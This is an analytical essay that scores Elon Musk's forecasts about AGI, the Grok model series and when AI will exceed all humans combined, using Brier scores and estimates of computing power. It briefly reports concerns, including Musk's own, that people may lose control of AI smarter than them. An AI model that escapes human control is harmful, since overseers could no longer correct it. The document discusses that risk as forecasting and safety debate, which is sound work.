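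The panel answered before the autumn's results in mathematics, and some of its members would probably give earlier dates now. According to Yudkowsky, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035 a week before Alpöge announced one. *2025 in AI predictions* records a mistake in the other direction by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, was proved with another company's model less than 11 months after McLau's deadline, so his forecast was off by much less than the 2035 one.

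## The odds that Grok 5 would reach AGI

In October 2025, Musk put the chance that Grok 5, a future model from his company xAI, would reach AGI at 10 percent. He rarely gives a probability for his predictions. xAI hasn't released Grok 5 yet, so nobody can say whether it qualifies. Musk has also predicted what earlier versions of Grok would do and when they would appear, and most of those predictions are easier to check.

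### New technology and new physics

xAI presented Grok 4 in a livestream on July 9, 2025. "I think it may discover new technologies as soon as later this year," Musk said, adding that he would be "shocked" if it hadn't done so in 2026. He expected Grok to "literally discover new technologies that are actually useful no later than next year". It might also discover new physics in 2026, and would "almost certainly" do so within two years. The deadlines are therefore December 31, 2026, for a useful technology and July 9, 2027, for new physics.

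Israel Hayom's *Musk makes audacious claim on Grok; crowd silent* (2025) reports that Musk didn't explain how a chatbot would make such discoveries, and that none of the xAI employees on stage responded. He did explain why Grok was improving, saying that Grok 4 had received 100 times as much training as Grok 2 (Buntz, 2025, *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*).

Musk also called Grok 4 "better than Ph.D. level in every subject, no exceptions". xAI paid the research organization Epoch AI to assess the model's mathematics. The resulting report, *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, found that Grok 4 was good at involved calculations and useful for searching the literature, but was only "improving at proofs from a low base". That makes mathematics an exception to Musk's claim, because people earn doctorates in it largely by proving things.

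Mathematics is nevertheless where Grok has come closest to what Musk promised. Ivanisvili and Xie (2026), in *Grokability in five inequalities*, report five new results that they reached in conversation with Grok and then verified themselves. One concerns sets of whole numbers in which few pairs have the same sum. In the set 1, 2, 5, 11, for example, every pair has a different sum. Mathematicians want to know how large such a set can be if its members all lie between 1 and some limit, and how the answer changes if a few repeated sums are allowed. Ivanisvili and Xie improved the known bounds. They also published their conversations with Grok, so other mathematicians can judge how much it contributed.

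*Almost-Orthogonality in Lp Spaces* (2026) describes how Grok Heavy, which runs several agents in parallel, built a counterexample for a question posed by the mathematician Anthony Carbery. The human mathematicians already knew that a counterexample should exist. Grok's version was too long and contained numerical errors, but its main idea was correct and revealed a pattern that led them to the best possible form of their theorem. They later used Grok to check about 30 inequalities, a task that had become "inexpensive and routine". In July 2026, Musk announced that Grok 4.5 had resolved a graph theory conjecture that had been open for about 30 years, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.5 Cracks 30-Year-Old Graph Theory Conjecture, Musk Says*.

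These are discoveries, and a person who made them would deserve credit as an author. But they aren't technologies, even by a standard generous enough to count the attack on HAWK as one, because a sharper bound adds to what people know without giving them a new method. They fall even further short of Musk's prediction because he also said "actually useful".

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Musk has not pointed to anything that an engineer at Tesla or SpaceX invented using Grok. An unannounced invention may exist, but he would have every reason to announce it. If "shocked" means he was 95 percent sure, a miss gives him a Brier score of 0.90. The deadline for new physics is seven months away, but the notable physics results of 2026 came from OpenAI and Google models.

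At the launch, Musk also expected the "first really good AI video game" and "probably the first watchable AI movie" in 2026. He gave no test for either, and people who dislike AI art will judge what is "watchable" much more strictly than people who enjoy it.

### ARC-AGI and the first hints about Grok 5

On August 21, 2025, six weeks after Grok 4 launched, Musk wrote of Grok 5, "I think it has a shot at being true AGI," and added that he hadn't felt that about anything before. IBTimes UK's *'The Holy Grail of AI?'* reproduces the post alongside a similar one from September 17. Between those dates, an X user shared a chart of Grok 4's results on the ARC-AGI test. "I now think xAI has a chance of reaching AGI with Grok 5," Musk replied, as quoted in Webull's *Elon Musk Thinks xAI Can Achieve AGI With Grok 5*. He said that he had "never thought that before", although he had written much the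 same thing four weeks earlier.

François Chollet, whose forecast for the sciences Musk later called conservative, created ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of small colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that every area enclosed by a blue line turns yellow, or that the largest shape moves to the bottom. Because each puzzle has its own rule, memorized facts help a system little. According to the test's website, as quoted by Webull, it measures the ability "to reason, solve novel problems, and adapt to new situations".

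That makes ARC-AGI a better test of intelligence than an exam that rewards knowledge, and Grok 4 did well on it for its time. It solved about 16 percent of the puzzles in the harder second version, more than competing commercial models. But ordinary people can solve these puzzles, and Grok 4 and its competitors failed most of them.

Even a perfect score on the puzzles would not show that a model is AGI. A low score is good evidence against AGI, because a system that can't solve puzzles most people find manageable lacks some part of human intelligence, but a high score rules out only that one failing. Each puzzle fits on a screen, has one correct answer and takes a few minutes. The solver never has to remember last week's work, ask a client what they meant, or notice that a decision made days earlier was a mistake. A bookkeeper has to do all three, so a system could solve every puzzle and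 still fail Musk's threshold for computer work.

Developers can also train a model specifically for this type of puzzle, using the published examples and others like them. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model reached roughly human scores on the first version of the test. Chollet called the result a real advance but didn't consider o3 to be AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks.

The chart gave Musk a reason to raise his estimate somewhat, since AI had been weak at unfamiliar problems, but it was little evidence of whether Grok 5 would do a month of office work.

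### Ten percent, or certain

In a post that TeslaMagz dates to October 18, Musk wrote that the probability of Grok 5 achieving AGI was "now at 10% and rising". In another post, which Teslarati also quotes, he wrote, "Grok 5 will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI."

At the time, Musk defined AGI by the computer-work threshold, and he put AI smarter than all humans combined three to five years away. He also proposed a coding contest between Grok 5 and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who once led Tesla's work on AI. Karpathy had just told Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade off. He replied to Musk that collaborating with Grok 5 would be better than competing against it.

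Either result of such a contest could mislead. If Grok 5 won, it would have matched a leading engineer at one kind of computer work, but it might still be unable to edit film or run payroll. It could also lose and still be as good as an ordinary programmer, which may be all that Musk's definition requires.

The Brier score shows how far apart his two posts are. If "will be" means 99 percent, the possible scores are as follows, with a skeptic's 1 percent for comparison:

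| Stated chance that Grok 5 is AGI | Score if it is | Score if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

If Grok 5 is not AGI, the first post will have been an excellent forecast and the second nearly the worst possible. Someone who believed the probability was 10 percent would expect a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.09 for forecasting 10 percent and 0.88 for forecasting 99 percent, so the two posts can't both give his forecast of the same event.

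Musk could defend the two posts by saying that the second covers more, but this works only if "indistinguishable" means that Grok 5 would seem like AGI to a casual user. Some users would have said the same of chatbots in 2023. Under a stricter meaning, Grok 5 could have a 10 percent chance of being AGI and an 89 percent chance of being something else that people can't tell apart from it only if AGI required some hidden quality, such as consciousness, and Musk defined AGI by what it can do. If a system can't do some computer work, the difference shows as soon as somebody assigns that work, and a system that never shows a difference on any assignment meets his definition.

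A bet could have shown which number Musk believed. Mowshowitz's *AI #139* records that Marcus offered him ten-to-one odds using the computer-work definition. Musk would have needed a 9.1 percent chance of winning to break even, so the bet was barely worth taking if he believed 10 percent. If he believed 99 percent, he was almost certain to win money that he could keep or give to charity. There is no sign that he accepted. He ignores most bets, but his silence fits the lower number better. Mowshowitz put the real chance of Grok 5 reaching AGI close to zero.

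Musk gave the lower number again on November 14, 2025, at a conference for investors in Baron Capital's funds, where he put the chance at about 10 percent and conceded that this wasn't high. He chose the modest figure in front of people with money to invest, so it is probably his actual estimate.

Musk's 10 percent forecast is also easy to defend whatever happens. If Grok 5 isn't AGI, a forecaster who said 1 percent will have done only slightly better than Musk. That outcome is 1.1 times as likely under the 1 percent forecast as under his (0.99/0.90), so it would be almost no evidence either way. A single failure can discredit the post that said "will be", but it would take dozens of similar forecasts to show whether events he gives a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time.

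The words "and rising" add less than they seem to, because a forecaster who expects to say 15 percent next month already has reason to say 15 percent now. The phrase is harmless if Musk meant only that his estimate had gone up since the summer, but many readers probably took it as a promise of higher estimates, and he has not published one since.

Musk later went back to sounding certain. When someone asked him about AGI in spring 2026, he answered "Grok 5". MindStudio, which sells software for building AI agents, acknowledged his poor record on dates but argued that xAI's computing power made the answer more than a boast. On September 14, another user asked how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, and Musk replied that it would be Grok 5, according to *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Neither reply includes a probability. Each could mean that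 Grok 5 will be AGI or that it is the first Grok with a chance of being AGI, and a reader who hadn't seen his 10 percent estimate would assume the former.

The prospect worried some people. TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI* pointed out that people might be unable to control a system that can out-think them. If there were a 10 percent chance of building such a system within months, alarm would be a more fitting response than Musk's excitement.

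Musk's 10 percent estimate for Grok 5 also has to be consistent with his wider forecasts. In late 2025 he expected Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, and he told the hosts of Moonshots that he thought AGI would arrive during 2026. If he put the odds of AGI that year at about 70 percent, most of that probability had to come from a rival's model or from a later Grok that xAI would train and release before the year ended. That is possible, but he never described how AGI would arrive in 2026 without Grok 5.

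### Six trillion parameters, or ten

Musk expects so much of Grok 5 mainly because of its size. At the Baron conference he said that it would have six trillion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), twice as many as the model underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4. He said it would handle text, images, video and sound, follow live video, and make its own tools to solve problems. He also promised that it would be the smartest AI in the world on every measure, by a significant margin. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, collects these claims and reports what has become of them.

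Larger models have generally been better when developers also gave them more data and computing power, so the plan was reasonable, but parameter counts are a poor guide to quality. Grok 4.5, from July 2026, was better than Grok 4 even though it had 1.5 trillion parameters, half as many as Musk's figures imply for the older model. 新智元 also cites GLM-5.4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu with 0.75 trillion parameters. The model runs some of its layers repeatedly and reportedly performs like models three or four times its size.

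Grok 5 may not be the model Musk described. On April 8, 2026, he said that xAI was training seven models at its Colossus II data center, including one with six trillion parameters and one with ten trillion, but he didn't say which would become Grok 5. If it is the larger one, the 10 percent chance he gave the previous autumn was for a different system.

His other reason is data. 钛媒体's *马斯克：Grok 4.6下周发布，SpaceX全量数据将用于模型训练* reported that Musk said during SpaceX's first earnings call, on August 4, that the company would add essentially everything it had ever produced to Grok's training. 新智元 puts this at 25 years of engineering data, from which he hopes to make the world's best AI engineer. No rival has such records, and they could make Grok unusually good at designing rockets. They would help it much less with drafting a contract or editing a film, and the computer-work threshold requires both.

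Colossus II supplies computing power to Anthropic as well as to Grok, according to a SpaceX filing cited by 新智元. The agreement with Anthropic covers about 325,000 Nvidia chips. A company that was sure its next model would be AGI would have a strong reason to use every chip itself. Renting many of them to a leading competitor makes more sense if the odds are 10 percent, though SpaceX may need the income or have more chips than its researchers can use.

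### The models that came instead

The first quarter of 2026 ended without Grok 5. xAI released a series of smaller updates, for which Musk also announced dates:

| Model | Date Musk gave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | Early January 2026 | Released around mid-February |
| Grok 4.6 | The week after August 4 | Released August 12 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 12 | Released September 21 |
| Grok 4.8 | Limited release in mid-November, then one or two weeks of tuning | Still in beta testing in early December |
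| Grok 5 | First quarter of 2026 | Not released |

The first of these dates comes from a post in which Musk promised Grok 4.20 "in 3 or 4 weeks" (Çelebi, 2025, *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.20 release in 3-4 weeks*). The evidence for its actual release is weaker. *Grok 4.20* (huneesoinsane, 2026), a personal blog post dated February 20, treats the model as that week's news.

Musk's dates were fairly accurate only when a model was nearly finished. He was right about Grok 4.6 a week ahead but missed with Grok 4.7 by nine days. The second delay had a reasonable cause. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, had penalized long replies too heavily, so Grok 4.7 gave up on hard tasks too early and didn't check its work carefully, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). Problems like this, which nobody can schedule in advance, help make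 a builder's timetable for AGI unreliable, because a training run can finish on time and still produce a model that needs more work.

On June 28, Musk promised a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, as IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reported. His company released a model in each of the next three months but none in October or November.

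### How the models ranked

Grok 4.5, released on July 8, was the first model since SpaceX went public and acquired Cursor, a startup that makes AI tools for programmers. In a post quoted by Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Musk called it "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". Opus is one of Anthropic's lines of models. According to Basenor, Musk admitted that it was "not quite as good as Fable", a stronger Anthropic line.

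Independent judges broadly agreed with the more modest version. Addy Osmani, a software engineer who writes about AI coding tools, considered the model a strong all-rounder that topped no leaderboard, and agreed with another user that it was "not the best at anything, and not the cheapest either". In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described Musk as competitive again, largely because of price, but still behind the leading laboratories.

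Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, according to the newsletter Smol AI. The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* reported that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, judged Grok 4.6 better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Cognition competes with Cursor, so it had no commercial reason to overrate a Grok model.

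In August, Musk replied to Cognition with a prediction that the next Grok model, Grok 4.7, with 2.1 trillion parameters, would surpass all existing models, though he said Anthropic might soon release better ones. By September 14, a week before the release, he was describing Grok 4.7 as roughly equal to Opus 5.0, not to the newer 5.1. Opus 5 and the stronger Fable 5 were already available when he made the August prediction, so by his own later account, Grok 4.7 didn't surpass all the models he had said it would.

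At launch, the company reported that Grok 4.7 scored 64 percent on a test of electrical engineering, up from 53 percent for Grok 4.6, according to BriefTea's *Grok 4.7 lands after two months of Musk teasing*. That is a real improvement, but the company ran the test itself, and the result doesn't show that Grok 4.7 is ahead of other companies' models.

On the same day in September, Musk predicted how three future Grok models would perform. Grok 4.8 would be a clear improvement, Grok 4.9 might match OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable, and Grok 5 would perhaps surpass everything. This implies that he expected to match those rival models two releases later, by which time the rivals would have advanced further.

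Grok 4.8 took longer than Musk expected. In mid-September he said that it would finish its main training that week and begin reinforcement learning. On November 10 he said that it had entered reinforcement learning and its scores were rising, but that its current state didn't impress him. He attributed the delay partly to engineers replacing much of the software that trains and runs the model with new code in C and C++, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*. The rewrite took six to eight months, according to 新智元, and Musk expects it to benefit later models, which would include Grok 5.

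### "Not as good"

Also on November 10, a user asked Musk whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's latest Opus model. Musk answered, "Not as good," and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that Grok 4.8 was still unreleased at the time. Musk added that Grok 5 should surpass Opus 5.5, perhaps in two or three months, which would mean between January 10 and February 10, 2027.

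Musk deserves credit for praising a competitor's product so warmly when his own was about to enter testing, which few chief executives would do. His estimate of Grok 4.8 also has more weight than his estimates usually have, because he had a strong incentive to rate it higher.

The second half of his answer is less credible. He was similarly optimistic about Grok 4.7 in August and withdrew the claim a month later, when the model was nearly ready. Grok 5 is still at the stage where he tends to be optimistic. He had earlier announced its release for the first quarter of 2026. If the latest date is now February 10, 2027, the release has slipped by more than ten months between two statements he made just under twelve months apart.

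Surpassing Opus 5.5 would also be a much smaller achievement than the one Musk predicted in 2025, when he said Grok 5 would beat every other AI on every measure and perhaps be AGI. He now hopes it will beat one rival model, which will be several months old by then. 新智元 reports that people on social media are already sharing what may be test output from an Opus 5.6, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed it.

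As of December 7, Grok 5 is unreleased, and its final size and the computing power behind it are undisclosed. Grok 4.8 is still in testing. Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) found no price, benchmark result or release date for Grok 4.8 on November 29, and the period Musk gave for its final tuning has since passed. Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*, traces a rumored December 9 launch to a faint "9" in an image circulating on X. The company hasn't confirmed the rumor.

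The 10 percent forecast can't succeed or fail until Grok 5 exists, and it has no deadline. Musk also decides which model gets the name. If the six-trillion-parameter model disappoints, the company could release it as Grok 4.9 and save "Grok 5" for a better one. He may not plan to do this, but the forecast would be a better bet if he couldn't choose which model it applied to.

The delay also makes the forecast easier to fulfill. In October 2025, a model that met Musk's definition of AGI by doing anything a person can do on a computer would have been years ahead of its rivals. AI has improved so much since then that a Grok 5 released in 2027 has a better chance of meeting that definition, but if the release slips far enough, several competitors may meet it first. The forecast was impressive mainly because Grok 5 was supposed to be imminent. Judging it fairly means comparing Grok 5 with Musk's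 2025 definition and checking whether another company's model met that definition earlier.

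## Smarter than all humans combined by about 2030

In the March 2024 post where he predicted AI smarter than any single human by 2025, Musk also gave his first target year for AI smarter than all humans combined. He has since made at least nine more forecasts of the latter, for years from 2027 to 2031, and none of those years has arrived.

| When | What he said | Latest date this allows |
|---|---|---|
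| March 13, 2024, on X | Probably by 2029 | End of 2029 |
| March 2024, Moonshots | 2029 or 2030 | End of 2030 |
| April 8, 2024, to Tangen | Probably in five years | April 2029 |
| December 2024, on X | Maybe by 2027 or 2028; about 100 percent by 2030 | End of 2028 as a guess, end of 2030 as a near-certainty |
| September 2025, All-In | Could happen by 2030 | End of 2030 |
| October 2025 | In three to five years | October 2030 |
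| Late 2025, Moonshots | "Confident" of 2030 | End of 2030 |
| January 22, 2026, Davos | 2030 or 2031 | End of 2031 |
| June 2026 | In four or five years | June 2031 |
| July 2026, The Economist | In around five years | July 2031 |

Boys Who Cried AI, a website that records AI forecasts, quotes the March 2024 post and lists it as closed and incorrect. That is fair for the post's 2025 prediction, but its 2029 prediction has three years left.

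In December 2024 Musk moved his guess from 2029 to 2027 or 2028 without giving a reason. His October 2025 estimate of "three to five years" still allowed for late 2028. Since then his dates have mostly moved later. The exception came in March 2026, when he replied that three years sounded right, which would mean 2029 if he was thinking of humanity as a whole.

By July 2026, Musk seemed less sure about 2030. If his best guess was then July 2031, he was giving 2030 no more than about an even chance, 19 months after calling it practically certain. "Around five years" could include the last months of 2030, but someone still almost sure of 2030 would more naturally have said "less than five".

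### The Economist interview

Musk made the latest and fullest of these statements in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor-in-chief, at Tesla's factory in Texas, published on July 23, 2026. She asked what the world would be like in ten years if he succeeded. According to a transcript of The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he expected AI in 2036 to be "far greater than the sum of human intelligence" and thought it might pass that sum in about five years, which he called "my guess."

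He then concluded that "there really won't be anything that AI can't do better than humans," except perhaps being human. That doesn't follow from every meaning of "sum". Ten thousand schoolchildren can do more arithmetic in a day than one accountant, but the accountant is still better at tax law. Musk seems to have moved from a claim about the total to a claim about every task without noticing.

Musk was more specific about programming, where he said AI already wrote software better than at least 90 percent of professional engineers. He said it would pass 99 percent and then reach "Stockfish level", after a chess program that easily beats the world's best player, Magnus Carlsen, and could probably do so on a phone. He expected the same to happen in every field. This is a clear account of how AI might overtake even the best individuals, but it doesn't explain how AI would go on to surpass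 everybody combined.

Musk also thought people were unlikely to still be in control in ten years, just as chimpanzees would not be in charge of anything that much smarter than they are. For safety, he wanted the leading AI companies to talk every few weeks and to let rivals test each new model for a week or two before its release. Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* reports that, under his proposal, governments would act only if a company ignored a danger that others had found. When Minton Beddoes mentioned setting up a system within six months, Musk replied that six months was a long time.

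Marcus named Minton Beddoes as one of the few mainstream journalists who challenge Musk. She pressed him hard on jobs, taxes and his control of SpaceX, but she only repeated the number in his five-year forecast before moving on. Musk later said that AI was "pretty much happening as I thought it would". She asked "Is it?" in surprise but did not pursue the point, although his date for AI smarter than any one human, the end of 2025, had passed seven months earlier.

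The Economist's own article, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, was more reserved. It says his predictions are worth taking seriously because no entrepreneur is doing more to shape the future, but adds that his decision to look on the bright side of AI "conveniently serves his own interests".

### What "combined" could mean

Musk's original claim to Tangen was about the "total amount of sort of sentient compute". Journalists reported it in different ways. DailyAI kept "sentient compute", while The Irish Times wrote that AI's capabilities would exceed those of all humans. Morris wrote "smarter than every human on earth", which could mean smarter than any individual human, something Musk expected by the end of 2025. When Musk repeated the forecast in 2026, the Hungarian newspaper Népszava took it to cover knowledge, behavior, culture and anything else that belongs to human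 intelligence.

Besides total computing power and the ability to outperform humanity working together, "combined" could refer to total intellectual output, meaning the proofs, programs, designs and books that AI and people each produce in a year. That comparison has to account for quality, because AI could produce more pages than people just by generating text that nobody reads.

Outperforming all of humanity working together is much harder than outperforming the best individual at some tasks, but only slightly harder at others. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. Combining people adds little in chess, so a program that can beat the best individual can probably beat everyone at once. But no individual could develop a vaccine alone, which involves designing it, running trials on tens of thousands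 of volunteers and building the factories. An AI could be a better biologist than anyone alive and still be far behind what the people who develop vaccines now can do together.

Nobody can fully test whether AI is smarter than all humans combined, because nobody can get eight billion people to cooperate on one problem, and the people working on it would use AI. The interpretation based on computing power is the only one that anyone can check with arithmetic. It is also the closest to what Musk said in April 2024 and to the argument he gave.

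### Tenfold every year

Musk based that argument on growth, telling Tangen that the amount of AI hardware coming online was increasing "at least by a factor of 10 every year", and perhaps every six to nine months. With "many, many software breakthroughs" as well, he said, the curve "looks insane". *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink (2024)*, a summary of the Moonshots episode from the previous month, reports him giving only the fastest of these rates, tenfold every six months.

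April 2024 to December 2026 is 32 months. Over that period, the amount of hardware would grow about 460-fold if it increased tenfold every year (10 to the power of 32/12), about 3,600-fold if it increased tenfold every nine months, and about 215,000-fold if it increased tenfold every six months.

Epoch AI, which tracks sales of AI chips, estimated at the start of 2026 that the world's total AI computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it grows about 24-fold in 32 months. If the trend has held through 2026, Musk's lowest figure was too high by a factor of 19 and his middle figure by a factor of 150.

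A factor of 24 in under three years is still extraordinary, and an informed person might have guessed a factor of ten a year for two reasons. The first is that Musk's own company, xAI, was growing faster than the industry. By his account, it needed five times as many chips for Grok 3 as for Grok 2. A new company starting from almost nothing can multiply its hardware several times in a year, but the whole industry can't, because chip factories take years to build.

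The second is software. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, which is like getting 2.8 times as much hardware each year. Multiplying this by the 3.3 for real hardware gives about nine, close to Musk's ten. This is the best defense of his figure, and by late 2025 he was using ten for hardware and software together. In April 2024, however, he gave ten as the rate for hardware alone and added software on top.

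### Counting brains

Whether slower growth makes the date unreachable depends on how far AI had to go, and judging that requires an estimate of the brain's computing power. The usual source is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of Carlsmith's methods is to count signals. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs between one and 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce what each signal does, matching the brain takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second.

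Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and unlikely that it would take more than 10²¹. The range is enormous because nobody knows how much of the detail inside a nerve cell matters for thinking. Some researchers suspect that a single cell does the work of a small network. If they are right, the low estimates are far too low.

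One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the format that AI developers commonly use, roughly the middle estimate for a human brain. On that estimate, matching the computing power of all humans combined would take about 8.3 billion chips.

Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips together had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s at the start of 2026. If that grows 3.3-fold in a year, it will reach about 50 million by the end of 2026. AI would then have about 0.6 percent of humanity's computing power and would need to grow another 166-fold to match it. At 3.3-fold a year, that would take 4.3 years (the logarithm of 166 divided by the logarithm of 3.3), so AI would pass humanity in April 2031.

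That is remarkably close to what Musk told The Economist. It would be a mistake to make much of the match, because it depends on the middle estimate for the brain. If the brain is worth a hundred times more, the crossing moves back by almost four years, and if it is worth a hundred times less, the crossing comes forward by the same amount. The rate of growth matters as well:

| Operations per second in one brain | If AI computing doubles every year | At 3.3-fold a year, the recent trend | At tenfold a year, Musk's figure |
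|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2034 | 2031 | 2029 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2041 | 2035 | 2031 |
| 10²¹ | 2054 | 2042 | 2035 |

Chips also rarely run at full speed, which requires a smaller correction. If they average 40 percent of their peak, every date in the middle column becomes about nine months later.

Musk's April 2024 forecast was also internally consistent. The world then had the equivalent of perhaps two million H100s. Five years of tenfold annual growth would have made that 200 billion, or about 24 per person, enough to pass humanity even if matching a brain took 20 H100s. Tenfold growth every six months fits his date much less well. If one H100 matched a brain, AI would have passed humanity in early 2026. For that to take five years, matching a brain would have had to require about two million H100s, more than Carlsmith considered likely. So Musk probably didn't calculate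 the date from the growth rate. "Five years" looks more like a round number he found plausible that happens to fit one of the rates he mentioned.

Electricity is the best reason to doubt that the recent trend will continue until 2031. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 8.3 billion of them would need 5.8 terawatts. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. If chips' energy efficiency keeps improving by about 40 percent a year, as it has, chips made in 2031 could do the same work with about 0.3 terawatts. That is still more than half of the electricity the United States now uses, not counting cooling.

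Musk warned of a power shortage at Davos, and he told The Economist that outside China, power and cooling were now holding AI back slightly more than chips were. He proposes putting data centers in orbit, where sunlight is plentiful. SpaceX would launch them, so he has an interest in the plan, but the shortage is real. If it limits AI computing power to doubling each year, that power would match all human brains combined in 2034, using the middle estimate for the brain.

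### From computing power to intelligence

The main objection to this arithmetic is that computing power isn't intelligence. In 2025, for example, the Bitcoin network's machines passed 10²¹ guesses a second at the puzzles that secure the currency, and each guess takes several thousand simple operations. That makes a few times 10²⁴ operations a second, about as many as all human brains together on the middle estimate. These aren't the operations that AI chips perform, but brains don't perform the chips' operations either. The network still isn't as smart as humanity, because its machines only guess numbers.

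Musk nevertheless tends to treat the two as the same. He told The Economist that digital intelligence "comes down to" how many chips and how much power a country has. Yet his example was Chinese AI companies, which he said were doing very well with "a relatively small amount of compute". He thought Moonshot's Kimi K3 was getting quite close to Anthropic's Fable, and concluded that these companies might lead the world once they had more chips. Their progress also suggests that good engineering can make up for a large shortage of chips, which would make total computing power a rough guide at best. SpaceX, conversely, has enough chips to rent some to Anthropic, but its own models trail Anthropic's.

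He went further on God Coded, a Tablet Magazine podcast with Liel Leibovitz, released on December 1, 2026. Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god* reports his view that even a population of trillions could not compete with digital intelligence. On the computing reading, this is less dramatic than it sounds, because raising the population from 8.3 billion to a trillion would delay the crossing by only four years at the recent rate of growth.

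In the same conversation, according to the Chinese version in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk said that turning even a small part of the sun's energy into computing would produce about a quadrillion times the intelligence of all human brains. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so all human brains together use about 170 gigawatts, and the sun's entire output is about two quadrillion times that. To reach a quadrillion with a small part of that output, computers would have to be far more energy-efficient than brains. On the middle estimate, an H100 uses 35 times as much power as a brain for the same number of operations. Future chips may well close that gap, but Musk gave no date for his claim, and it does not help decide between 2031 and 2041.

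Musk's defenders have a good reply to the objection about Bitcoin. Their argument requires only an AI that can do a person's intellectual work. It doesn't assume that computing power is intelligence. Once such an AI exists, the number of copies that can run at once depends on the number of chips. Adding a billion copies then takes only hardware, not the decades needed to add a billion capable people to the workforce.

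AI could match humanity's total intellectual output before it matches humanity's total computing power. Suppose that a billion people each do 2,000 hours of knowledge work a year, or two trillion hours in all. A copy of an AI running nonstop at human speed would work 8,760 hours a year, so about 230 million copies would match that total. If each copy needs one H100, the world will have enough chips in the spring of 2028, three years before AI passes humanity in raw computing power.

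But those copies have to be good enough, and at present they aren't. OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the afternoon-length research tasks that its staff gave them in October 2026. Running twice as many of those agents would also double the number of failures that people have to clean up. So the output reading comes true only once there are enough chips and AI can do the work reliably. Growth in hardware helps to predict only when there will be enough chips. If there are enough by 2028 but AI isn't reliable until 2035, the output reading won't come true until 2035.

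Humanity working together is also harder to beat because groups are often wiser than their members, who make different mistakes. If 101 people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If 101 copies of one program always give the same answer, the majority is right 60 percent of the time, the same as a single copy. Real copies vary somewhat, and a developer can mix models from several companies, so the actual disadvantage is smaller. It is still a reason to think that a billion copies would be less capable together than a billion people of equal ability.

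Musk's own chimpanzee comparison supports the opposite conclusion. No number of chimpanzees could design a rocket, because combining them doesn't supply the abilities each one lacks. If AI were that far ahead of us, a few thousand copies might outperform all of humanity, whether or not the world's chips had overtaken its brains. I think this is the strongest case for expecting AI to surpass all humans combined soon after it passes the best individuals.

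But it fits poorly with the reasoning Musk gave. If intelligence adds up, so that enough ordinary minds equal one great one, then his totals of computing power are relevant and 2031 is a reasonable middle guess, with several years of uncertainty either way. Otherwise, the totals are little help in predicting when AI will outdo humanity, and the hardware growth he described to Tangen can't be used to work out the date.

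## How the dates have moved, and why

Two of Musk's deadlines have passed so far, and he missed both. The table lists his main predictions in the order he made them.

| Date said | Threshold | Deadline | Lead time | Hedge | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 12, 2023 | One-human | July 2028 or July 2029 | 5 to 6 years | "Surprised" if it takes longer | Open |
| November 29, 2023 | One-human | November 29, 2026 | 3 years | "I would say" | Missed, on the more natural reading |
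| April 8, 2024 | One-human | End of 2025, or April 8, 2026, at the outside | 21 to 24 months | "Probably" | Missed |
| April 8, 2024 | All-humans | April 2029 | 5 years | "Probably" | Open |
| June 2025 | One-human | End of 2026 | 18 months | None | Open, with the evidence slightly against it |
| October 2025 | Computer-work, by Grok 5 | None, but Musk expected Grok 5 by March 2026 | About 5 months | 10 percent | Open, because Grok 5 is unreleased |
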